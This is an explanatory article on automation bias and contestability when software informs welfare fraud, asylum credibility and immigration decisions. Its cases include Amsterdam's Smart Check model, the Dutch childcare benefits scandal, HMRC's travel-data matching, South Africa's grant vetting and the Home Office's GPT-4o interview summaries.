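# Automation bias and contestability when algorithms inform legal and credibility judgements

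## What these systems decide and the terms needed to discuss them

Public bodies in many countries use software to help them judge individual people. A judge deciding on bail may receive a score for how likely the defendant is to offend again, a welfare agency may receive a list of claims that look wrong, and a police officer may receive a name for a face on camera. In most such cases an official still makes the formal decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to do nothing because the system gave no alert, even when available evidence contradicts the system. Early research on it dealt mostly with pilots. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to dispute a machine-informed finding and have it changed. The two are connected because when an official misses an error, the affected person has to find it, usually with less information about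 how it arose.

### Credible, anomalous, permitted

Software now informs judgements about whether a person is credible, whether a case is anomalous, and whether to grant something, such as release, entry or a benefit.

Asylum officials constantly have to judge credibility, since a claim may rest on little besides the applicant's own account. In Britain, the Home Office (the interior ministry) gives them summaries of asylum interviews, which a large language model writes from the transcripts. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that officials with a summary reviewed them 23 minutes faster on average. The tool does not assess whether the applicant is truthful, but an official who reads the summary first may judge the account's consistency against it. If the summary omits a date, a later mention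 of that date could look like an addition to the story.

An anomalous case is one whose records do not fit together as the agency expects. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to people living in the UK. In 2025 it used a Home Office match between airline data and its list of claimants to find people who seemed to have moved abroad. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each claimant's payments as it did so. Some of these people had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned across the land border from Ireland, so the data showed a departure but no return. The data also record intentions to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a real one.

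Some automated systems grant permission, such as permission to travel to Canada. Many visitors who do not need a visa must get an electronic travel authorization before they fly there. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* describes how, for some of these applications, software applies rules that immigration officers wrote and issues the final approval itself.

These findings differ in how easily anyone can show that they are wrong. Whether a mother lives in Belfast is a factual question that a payslip may settle. A permission that follows from written criteria is also fairly easy to check by applying the criteria again. When permission depends on a prediction, as it often does with bail, nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. If an asylum interview describes events that left no other record, the official has nothing to check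 the account against and the applicant has no further evidence to offer.

### Full automation and decision support

Under full automation, the software's output is the decision. In decision support, software gives an official a score, flag, match or summary, and the official formally decides. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses both. It approves some travel authorizations with no officer involved. For routine visitor visa applications from overseas, software approves eligibility, then an officer assesses whether the applicant is inadmissible and makes the final decision. Other tools only distribute files among officers. The government does not require an impact assessment for a tool that neither makes nor recommends a decision.

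Many legal systems put their strictest rules on full automation. France had an early version of such a rule in 1978, and the best-known one today is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, or authorisation by law. Even these cases require safeguards, which may include a right to have a human intervene.

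One reason for the distinction is dignity. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes the rule as protection against becoming the mere object of a machine decision. There are also practical reasons, since an official can consider a fact the database has no field for, explain the outcome to the person it affects, and answer for it afterwards. South Africa relied heavily on automation to decide who got a social relief grant, and its High Court held that the automated vetting was unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed.

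All of this assumes that an official does more than sign the decision. British law now uses the test of "meaningful human involvement" to determine whether a person, and not only a machine, took a decision. Under the UK's Article 22A, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision without such involvement counts as solely automated, even if an official signs it.

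The asylum summaries show why the line is hard to draw. In an April 2026 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister stated that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the campaigning Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers read the tool's text before they decide, so a human signature at the end does not undo its influence. They add that no rule obliges caseworkers to check the output against its source. Both accounts can be true, because an official may read all the evidence with the summary in mind.

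Canada has tried to limit the danger by automating approvals but not refusals. IRCC (2022) announced that its visitor visa system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications", and a later briefing note, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, repeats that only officers can refuse an application. This is a real constraint, but it leaves open what happens to the files that the software does not approve. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* draws on immigration lawyers and a recent study to argue that triage shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. A study of the same triage system, *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), compared the department's own impact assessment with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The assessment stressed transparency and safeguards, while applicants pieced together explanations from one another because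 they could not see how decisions were made. The Reddit posts are decent evidence of that confusion, but they cannot establish that triage changed anyone's result.

The harm may also come before the decision. When HMRC opened its 23,794 enquiries, payments had already stopped, although it had not yet found anyone ineligible.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score is a number that ranks cases by how strongly they resemble what the agency is looking for. The threshold is the score, chosen by someone, above which the agency treats a case as risky, suspicious or a match. HMRC's match used a very simple threshold of 12 weeks' absence. In the 2024 pilot, the Home Office passed on details of claimants whom the travel data showed as absent for longer than that. The pilot looked back over 12 months and the 2025 rollout over five years, so an absence more than a year old could now bring a family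 under suspicion.

The base rate is the share of all cases that contain what the agency is looking for. A false positive is a person whom the software wrongly flags, matches or rates as high risk. A false negative is a case that the software should have flagged but did not.

In a hypothetical example, an agency runs 10,000 benefit claims through a program, and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. The program flags 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

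| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | 180 (true positives) | 490 (false positives) |
| Software does not flag it | 20 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) |

The program sorted about 95% of the claims correctly, yet only 180 of the 670 people it flagged (27%) have a wrong claim. A caseworker who takes a flag to mean "probably fraud" will be mistaken nearly three times in four. This is mainly because the base rate is low: there are so many correct claims that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the wrong claims do. If 20% of claims were wrong and the program's error rates stayed the same, 82% of its flags would be right.

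Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose the agency raises it until the program flags only 1% of correct claims and catches 60% of wrong ones. False positives fall from 490 to 98, and false negatives rise from 20 to 80. Which threshold is better is a matter of judgement that depends on how one weighs a wrongly stopped payment against an undetected overpayment, and on whether a flag leads to a stopped payment.

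Real base rates for fraud seem to be low. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a ministerial answer of October 2026 that put benefit fraud at 2.2%, without saying what it is a percentage of. HMRC's estimate for Child Benefit, 2.0%, covers fraud and error together and is a share of spending. Neither figure can go straight into a table like the one above, which needs a share of claimants.

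A good data match narrows the pool to people among whom the base rate is much higher. Even so, the National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed only 38% of the matches it investigated in the first rollout as ineligible. Another 59% were eligible or left the exercise because of checks on payroll records. Over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning, according to the office's announcement of the report, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

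In the pilot, the confirmed share was 54%. Changes in procedure make the two stages hard to compare, but HMRC says the share dropped because, during the rollout, it began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without further documents. If that is right, the number of false positives recorded depends partly on how hard it is to answer an accusation. Strict document requirements will leave some eligible people recorded as ineligible because they could not find the documents, and telephone confirmation will let some ineligible people through. Both kinds of mistake make the agency's measured error rate less accurate.

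### What officials do with an output

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It reports that the bias persists with newer AI tools. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. The review mentions settings such as aviation, medical diagnosis and writing with a chatbot, but not courts or benefit offices. It therefore gives good reason to look for the bias in courts and benefit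 offices, but little indication of how large it will be there.

Automation bias produces two types of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as when a caseworker stops a payment because of a travel match even though the payroll file shows the claimant at work in Leeds. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when an asylum official overlooks a medical detail in the transcript because the summary did not mention it.

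People also sometimes reject algorithmic advice that is better than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief, so the same official may defer to a flag on one claimant and dismiss the same flag on another. An override is an official's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The number of overrides in an office is hard to interpret without knowing which of the overridden outputs were wrong. A high number could reflect careful correction, aversion to good advice, or prejudice.

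A presumption of reliability is a rule of assuming that a computer worked properly unless someone shows otherwise. Under this rule, a person who says the computer's record is false must first produce some evidence that the computer did not work properly.

### Two questions that need separate answers

Officials may correct the machine's errors even when the affected person has no way to make them do so, and they may fail to correct errors until the affected person makes them.

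HMRC's exercise used both combinations within about a year. In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone and dropped 12% of the matches as a result. Officials corrected the system's output without involving the claimants, who were protected only as long as HMRC chose to keep the check in place. For the rollout, HMRC used temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Its data-sharing arrangements did not require it to notify the Home Office or the board that had approved the scheme.

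Correction then depended much more on the claimants. Claimants whom the data showed travelling to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls. Within weeks of the first problems, it brought back a simplified payroll check, restored some payments automatically and began to accept confirmation by phone. People did get wrong findings reversed, but only after the officials' own check had failed them and they had gone without the money for a period.

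The asylum tool is in a worse, or at least less certain, position on both counts. Before the Home Office pilot began using the summaries, technical specialists reviewed every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This was sensible, but it meant that the pilot could not test whether officials would have noticed the faults. The 11 interviewees felt that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are poorly placed to observe this kind of influence in themselves. All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The group campaigns against these tools, but the figure comes from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group also found that the Home Office still does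 not tell applicants when it uses AI to summarise their case. Applicants who do not know that a summary exists cannot ask for a correction and must rely on the caseworker to spot any mistakes.

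## How a risk score turns a benefit claimant into a fraud suspect

Welfare agencies have far more claimants than inspectors, so they have to choose whom to investigate. A fraud model makes that choice by comparing each claimant with people whom the agency investigated in the past. Most agencies do not disclose the details of their models, but Amsterdam gave journalists the code and test results of its model, Smart Check, which makes it possible to follow a claimant through each step.

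### From old case files to a new suspect

The developers start with past cases, each labelled with the outcome that the model should predict. Amsterdam used 3,400 earlier investigations of welfare recipients, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The label was "investigation worthy", which is broader than fraud. An investigation there can end in a rejection, a lower payment or a request to correct the paperwork, so the label probably covers confused applicants as well as dishonest ones. The city also admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical companion piece, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

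The software compares facts about each person, called features. Smart Check used 15, including earlier benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes, but it could not avoid them all. Even the number of addresses may differ between recent migrants and people who have lived in one flat for thirty years.

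A training algorithm then finds which features correlated with the label and uses them to score each new applicant. Amsterdam set its threshold at 0.56 and referred anyone who scored above it to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or, in some cases, visit the home unannounced. Payments could stall during the investigation.

According to Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, an employee of the enforcement department checks what the model flags. This is a safeguard against automatic rejection, but the employee opens a file that the software has already marked as suspicious. A cash deposit or a frequent overnight guest looks more suspicious there than it would in a file chosen at random.

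### How many flags are right

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 2% commit fraud. Its model flags 80% of the 2,000 fraudulent claimants and 10% of the 98,000 honest ones. That gives 1,600 true flags and 9,800 false ones, so about 14% of the people flagged are fraudulent.

The table shows how much that share changes with the threshold and the base rate. The second and third rows raise the threshold and use invented but plausible error rates. The last three rows keep the original error rates and change only how common fraud is.

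| Situation | Fraudulent claimants flagged | Honest claimants flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% fraud, original threshold | 1,600 of 2,000 | 9,800 | 14% |
| 2% fraud, higher threshold | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,960 | 34% |
| 2% fraud, very high threshold | 400 of 2,000 | 294 | 58% |
| 0.5% fraud, original threshold | 400 of 500 | 9,950 | 4% |
| 10% fraud, original threshold | 8,000 of 10,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
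| 50% fraud, original threshold | 40,000 of 50,000 | 5,000 | 89% |

The bottom row resembles the data agencies use to build these models, though it looks absurd as a description of welfare claimants. Over half of Amsterdam's training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", because they came from people already chosen for investigation. In the actual population, caseworkers flagged about 7%. A model with unchanged error rates can therefore be right about nearly nine in ten of its flags during development and about one in seven afterwards.

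The mismatch also distorts the threshold. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% probability in training data where half the cases were positive, so that an applicant's features raised the odds from 1:1 to about 1.27:1. In a population where 7% of cases are positive, the odds start at 7:93, and multiplying them by 1.27 gives a probability of about 9%. An applicant who scored just above the threshold would be very unlikely to have anything wrong with the application. This is a simplification, because the 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, not the share with real errors, but Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low for live use.

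### Labels that only investigations can produce

An agency usually learns that a claimant cheated only if somebody investigates. Claimants who aren't investigated stay unlabelled, and the developers of the next model have to decide how to treat their records.

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants and a 2% fraud rate. Last year inspectors checked 1,000 people in the first district and 250 in the second, perhaps because the first has a bad reputation, and found 20 frauds in the first and 5 in the second. If the developers count everyone without a recorded fraud as honest, the first district looks four times as risky. When the agency divides next year's checks in that proportion, it finds 20 and 5 again, and the figures seem to confirm the model. If it sends all its inspectors to the first district, it will record no more fraud in the second.

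Developers can avoid this mistake by training only on people whom the agency investigated, as Amsterdam did. In the example, they would find the correct 2% in both districts. But within a district, inspectors usually choose people who look suspicious to them rather than choosing at random. If they have often been wrong about one ethnic group, the model may reproduce the error. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, made this objection to historical data in the Pulitzer Center account.

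Investigating a small random sample of claimants each year would help, because the resulting labels would not depend on who was already under suspicion. The agency could also use the sample to estimate its base rate of fraud. The drawback is that if 2% of claimants commit fraud, about 98 of every 100 people investigated in the sample would be honest.

The strength of this feedback loop in real welfare systems remains uncertain. Amsterdam stopped after one pilot, before Smart Check's flags could be used to train a successor, so the pilot offers evidence about inherited labels but not about the effects of several rounds of retraining.

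### Nationality and "all or nothing" in the Netherlands

The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax service had already shown how badly this could go. The service administers an allowance for formal childcare costs. About 583,000 households were receiving it when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, examined the service's use of nationality data. The service pays the allowance in advance and settles the account later, so it often has to reclaim some of the money.

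The authority's statement *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory* describes three unlawful practices. In May 2018 the tax service still had some 1.4 million people on file as dual nationals, although it should have deleted this information in 2014 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). It used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud. It also used whether applicants were Dutch as an indicator in a system that automatically marked applications as risky. Two parents with otherwise identical applications could therefore receive different risk ratings if one was Dutch and the other was not.

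The government accepted these conclusions, and in December 2021 the authority fined the tax service €2.75 million. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, calling the case an example of unlawful processing "with an algorithm". That description fits the risk system, but it would be wrong to trace every accusation to the software, because Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that officials also used the records of second nationality themselves when they decided which families to investigate.

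Accusations were ruinous because of how the tax service recovered money. Under its "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could not document the full costs, or had not paid the full required personal contribution, could lose the allowance for the entire year. For example, a mother who received €10,000 and could not prove one payment of €400 might have owed all €10,000, while a proportionate correction would have cost her a few hundred euros at most.

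This rule was separate from the risk model, but it changed what a flag meant. Many honest families will be missing a receipt. If any missing receipt is grounds for reclaiming a year's money, almost any thorough investigation can appear justified, and selecting the family looks like a success. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the demands drove some families into poverty. The scandal eventually brought down the government, but the data protection authority complained in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" in how agencies use algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

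### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the childcare scandal became public. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and no discrimination. To test for discrimination they had to define it, which turned out to be hard. Lighthouse Reports obtained the following figures for the city's original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
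|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the fourth, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Both results can be true because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. It is unclear from the figures whether this difference came from the applications or from the judgement of the people who labelled them.

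When base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect model cannot give both groups the same rate of false positives, the same rate of missed cases and the same share of wrong flags at once, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure in the table, so that the burden of pointless investigations would fall evenly. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, which is slightly too strong, since a more accurate model can improve on several measures together.

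The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies seldom do. Their bias ran in the opposite direction, and they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

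To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applicants who warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among applicants who had nothing to investigate. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened. So did the gap between full-time parents, who were already wrongly flagged more often, and other people.

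In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted investigation. The city ended the pilot in November.

The evidence that the bias had reversed is weaker than it sounds. Even if the model had wrongly flagged 300 people from a pool with as many women as men, a 22% difference would fairly often arise by chance. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them, which would leave the city without a direct comparison. The city did not need to prove that Smart Check was discriminatory to stop it, because the city had set out to show that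 the model was fairer and more accurate and could not show either.

The caseworkers, whose biases the city had just measured, took over again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found it hard to see this as neutral, because returning the work to them was also a decision.

Rotterdam's example suggests that an agency can at least avoid cruder mistakes. The city discontinued its own fraud score in 2023 after reporters exposed biases, especially against migrant mothers. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that anyone who had scrutinised the algorithm's categories could have seen the problem beforehand. This is persuasive for Rotterdam, but Amsterdam scrutinised its categories and removed the obvious ones, and its first model still wrongly flagged migrants more often.

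### Automated vetting in South Africa

Software can also make a poor person look ineligible without any prediction or ranking. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults with almost no income. Every month, the social security agency, SASSA, checks each applicant against government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and civil registration, and asks the applicant's bank how much money came in that month. If the deposits exceed R624, the applicant fails.

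These rules are simple but easy to apply wrongly. The databases keep listing people who have left a job or a college. The bank check does not distinguish wages from a loan, a gift or cash that someone is holding for a relative, so if a woman receives R700 to pass on to her cousin, the software counts it as her income. Where the bank check and the databases disagreed, the bank check prevailed. A rejected applicant could appeal online but could not submit new evidence. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a comparable flaw in how it assessed income, because it treated averaged annual earnings as what people had actually earned each fortnight.

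In January 2025 the High Court of South Africa declared both kinds of check invalid, along with the online-only application and the ban on new evidence (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). Judge Leonard Twala agreed with the government that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but he held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments. He also found that, to reduce the number of recipients and save money, the state kept using checks it knew were unreliable. Twala noted that the bank check was fully automated, but most of his reasoning would also apply to a clerk using the same databases and definition of income.

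The number of people the checks wrongly exclude is uncertain. In the High Court, the organisations bringing the case cited an estimate of 35%, which researchers had inferred from officials' remarks that the unemployment data were one to two years old. The judge accepted that the errors shut out many eligible people but did not adopt a figure. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations cited a 33% database error rate and a 99% rejection rate for applicants' appeals when the case went to appeal. Where applicants cannot submit new evidence, a rejected appeal is weak evidence of whether the original decision was correct.

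It is also hard to tell how much the new digital process contributed to the fall in approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's explainer attributes the fall to that process, but the same regulations cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, which would have excluded people under any method of checking.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. Three months later, it had still not ruled, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

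### The agencies' case for scoring

The best argument for a fraud score is that an agency without one still has to investigate somebody. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited the home of every applicant. Random checks would be less intrusive overall but still fall mostly on honest people. In the example with 100,000 claimants, 2,960 random investigations would find about 59 frauds, and the other 2,901 would be of honest people. With the higher threshold, the model finds 1,000 frauds in the same number of investigations, and 1,960 are of honest people. If the model is anywhere near that good, fewer honest claimants are investigated and inspectors waste less time.

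Agencies, however, usually use risk scores in place of caseworkers' judgement, which is much better than chance, and seldom in place of random checks. By Amsterdam's own figures, over half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, so a substantial minority did find some. The city's council of benefit recipients and advocates put the fraud rate among applications at only about 3%. Fraud and wrongdoing are not quite the same thing, but the difference between the two rates is large enough to suggest that caseworkers were selecting fairly well. Smart Check did not outperform them. The city had hoped the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, but abandoned it after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

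South Africa's government instead argues from scale. About 15 million people are in the grant system, and the government's lawyers told the appeal court that having humans process them would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. They conceded that outdated databases can wrongly exclude people, but said applicants could appeal and have their information corrected. Scale is a strong argument against reviewing every file by hand, but it does not justify counting a loan as income. Appeals could also do little to correct errors under the rule that barred new evidence, which the government conceded in the High Court was too narrow.

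Even with an accurate risk score, an honest claimant who is flagged one year is likely to be flagged again the next, because the score relies on traits that mostly stay the same, such as past claims or number of addresses. With 2,960 random checks a year, by contrast, every honest claimant has about a 3% chance of being investigated, whether or not they were investigated the year before.

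## How software output is used to judge whether someone is telling the truth

Asylum applicants seldom have documents that can prove their case, as a payslip can for a benefit claimant, so officials have to decide whether to believe them. Some agencies now use software to summarise what applicants say or to compare it with recordings of their voices and data from their phones. Researchers have also built systems that rate a person's honesty directly.

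### Why a small discrepancy can decide a claim

According to Sweeney's *Credibility, Proof and Refugee Law*, officials usually check whether the parts of an account agree with one another (internal consistency), whether it fits known facts (external consistency), and whether it is plausible. The known facts come largely from reports on the applicant's country. The Irish Legal Aid Board's *The Credibility Indicators* (2017) adds a check on whether the account contains as much detail as one would expect from a person of that age, region and education who had lived through the events. Sweeney objects that the first three checks do not settle how consistent or plausible an account has to be.

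Suppose an asylum applicant tells one official that the police arrested him in March and tells another that it was in May. Neither official can check the arrest, but the discrepancy is easy to see and becomes a reason to doubt him. If the arrest is his only reason to fear going home, the claim fails. British law has made such doubts more damaging. For claims lodged since 28 June 2022, the Nationality and Borders Act requires applicants to show that it is more likely than not that they have a characteristic, such as a political opinion, for which they fear persecution. Previously, a "reasonable degree of likelihood" was enough at this stage too.

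Honest people contradict themselves fairly often. In a *British Medical Journal* study, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) interviewed 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in Britain twice about the same events. The two accounts often differed, especially in peripheral details. Among refugees with severe post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews.

### The Home Office's interview summaries

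The British tool that summarises asylum interviews runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group. The Home Office has not published the prompt, the instructions that govern what the model includes. A legal opinion that the group commissioned centres on the fact that the model writes new sentences rather than simply extracting existing ones. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* also describes the risk that this new text can leave out facts that matter to a decision.

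In an invented example, the applicant is a trade unionist who moved from her home town to the capital. At her interview she says, "The police never arrested me while I lived at home." The interviewer is short of time and does not ask about the capital. The summary reads, "The applicant stated that the police never arrested her." But in the written statement her lawyer sent in earlier, she describes spending two nights in a police cell in the capital after a strike.

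An official who compares the summary with the statement will find a flat contradiction about the most important event in the claim. The summary's sentence gives no sign that five words are missing, so the comparison makes her seem untruthful. Only the transcript contains the phrase that reconciles the two documents, and even an official who opens it to confirm the contradiction might stop at "never arrested me". Acting on the summary's false sentence would be a commission error. If the summary had instead left out an arrest that she did describe, the danger would be an omission error.

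An asylum applicant may correct the record of her interview, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, but she cannot see the AI summary, so a legal right to correct personal data is of little use to her.

The pilot version of the summary tool gave no references to the transcript, so checking one sentence could mean searching 50 pages. The Home Office evaluation describes leaving them out as a deliberate choice to keep the tool technically simple. Of the 26 officials who answered its survey, only 11 (42%) felt that the summary gave them the right amount of information, and six (23%) were not fully confident in it.

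### How often the summaries fail

Illingworth quotes Home Office replies to a freedom of information request that give failure figures for the period since the roll-out. Specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The reply does not explain the other 19. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed again. If the second review is more reliable, the confirmed failures are 15% of the original sample.

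Open Rights Group treats both figures as significantly worse than the 9% that specialists removed in the pilot. They may well be, but the tests were different. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. The newer marking form fails a summary if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency or is "not useful as a case-orientation aid", so some of the 45 failed summaries may have been accurate but useless. The form is more lenient about omissions, because a bad score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, cannot by itself fail the summary. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, sampling error alone would put the true failure rate anywhere from about 17% to 28%.

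The widely quoted figure that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries between April and July 2026 is a rough estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The figure assumes one summary per case and four months at about 17,500 cases each. The tool went live on 27 April, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, so the period was closer to three months and the share would be nearer 0.4%. That is still a very small share of documents that may influence whether someone gets protection.

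Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even one summary in twenty was unfit for use, they could have reported thousands. Some caseworkers probably noticed faults but did not bother to report them, and others may not have noticed any.

### What the Home Office says in its defence

A Home Office spokesperson repeated to WIRED that officials decide the claims, and said the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The minister's answer also refers to routine quality checks on whether the official considered every document submitted in support of the claim. These checks can catch an official who ignored a medical letter, but they would be less useful for the trade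 unionist, whose official considered her statement and held it against her.

The main claim for the tool is that it saves time. In the pilot, the saving was 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the transcript, while ministers maintain that officials read everything. Illingworth's argument goes a little too far, because a person who already knows what a claim is about can read 50 pages faster without skipping any, and the pilot did not measure how closely anyone read. But 23 minutes is a lot to attribute to knowing the subject in advance alone. The times were also self-reported, from 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

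Quality reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups. This is mildly reassuring, but the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries and, according to the evaluation, the pilots were small and the units unrepresentative.

It is also unclear whether faster reading has produced faster decisions. According to Open Rights Group calculations reported by Electronic Immigration Network, the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases also changed, so these figures do not show that the tool slowed anyone down, but they make it hard to cite the department's overall output as evidence of a benefit.

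Outsiders have little other information to rely on. In a June 2026 decision notice, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, the British information regulator (ICO) allowed the department to withhold material about the pilots' evaluation.

### The policy search tool

A second tool, which all asylum decision-makers had received by July 2025, affects external consistency. An official types a question, and the software finds and summarises passages from the Home Office's notes on conditions in particular countries. In the pilot it saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while the official wrote the decision. Users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Officials still have to open the full note. Because the tool gives references, its mistakes are easier to trace than mistakes in the interview summaries.

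Software can omit a qualification. If it shortens "the police protect women in the largest cities" in a note to "the police protect women", a villager's true account of police indifference will seem to conflict with the facts.

*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by Britain's chief inspector of borders, found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. In the inspectorate's mid-2025 survey of decision-makers, 95 respondents had used the search tool and only six had used the summaries. Among the 138 who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the information was accurate and relevant and 21 disagreed. Inspectors also found that staff had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In April 2026 a minister said that specialists were still testing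 the search tool, and by August his successor had confirmed that testing had ended.

### Dialects and phones in Germany

In 2017, Germany's asylum agency, the BAMF, began using software to check whether applicants' dialects match the countries they say they come from. An applicant without valid papers describes a picture over the telephone for about two minutes. The software compares the recording with samples of known dialects and gives a percentage for each, such as 70% Levantine Arabic. The result goes into the applicant's file, and the official can ask about any mismatch.

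The agency put the software's success rate for the main Arabic dialects at about 80% in the early days and about 85% by late 2018. It later extended the software to Farsi, Dari and Pashto. An official cannot use the Arabic figure to judge how far to trust a result in Pashto, and even within Arabic, the software can do badly on one dialect and still have a high average.

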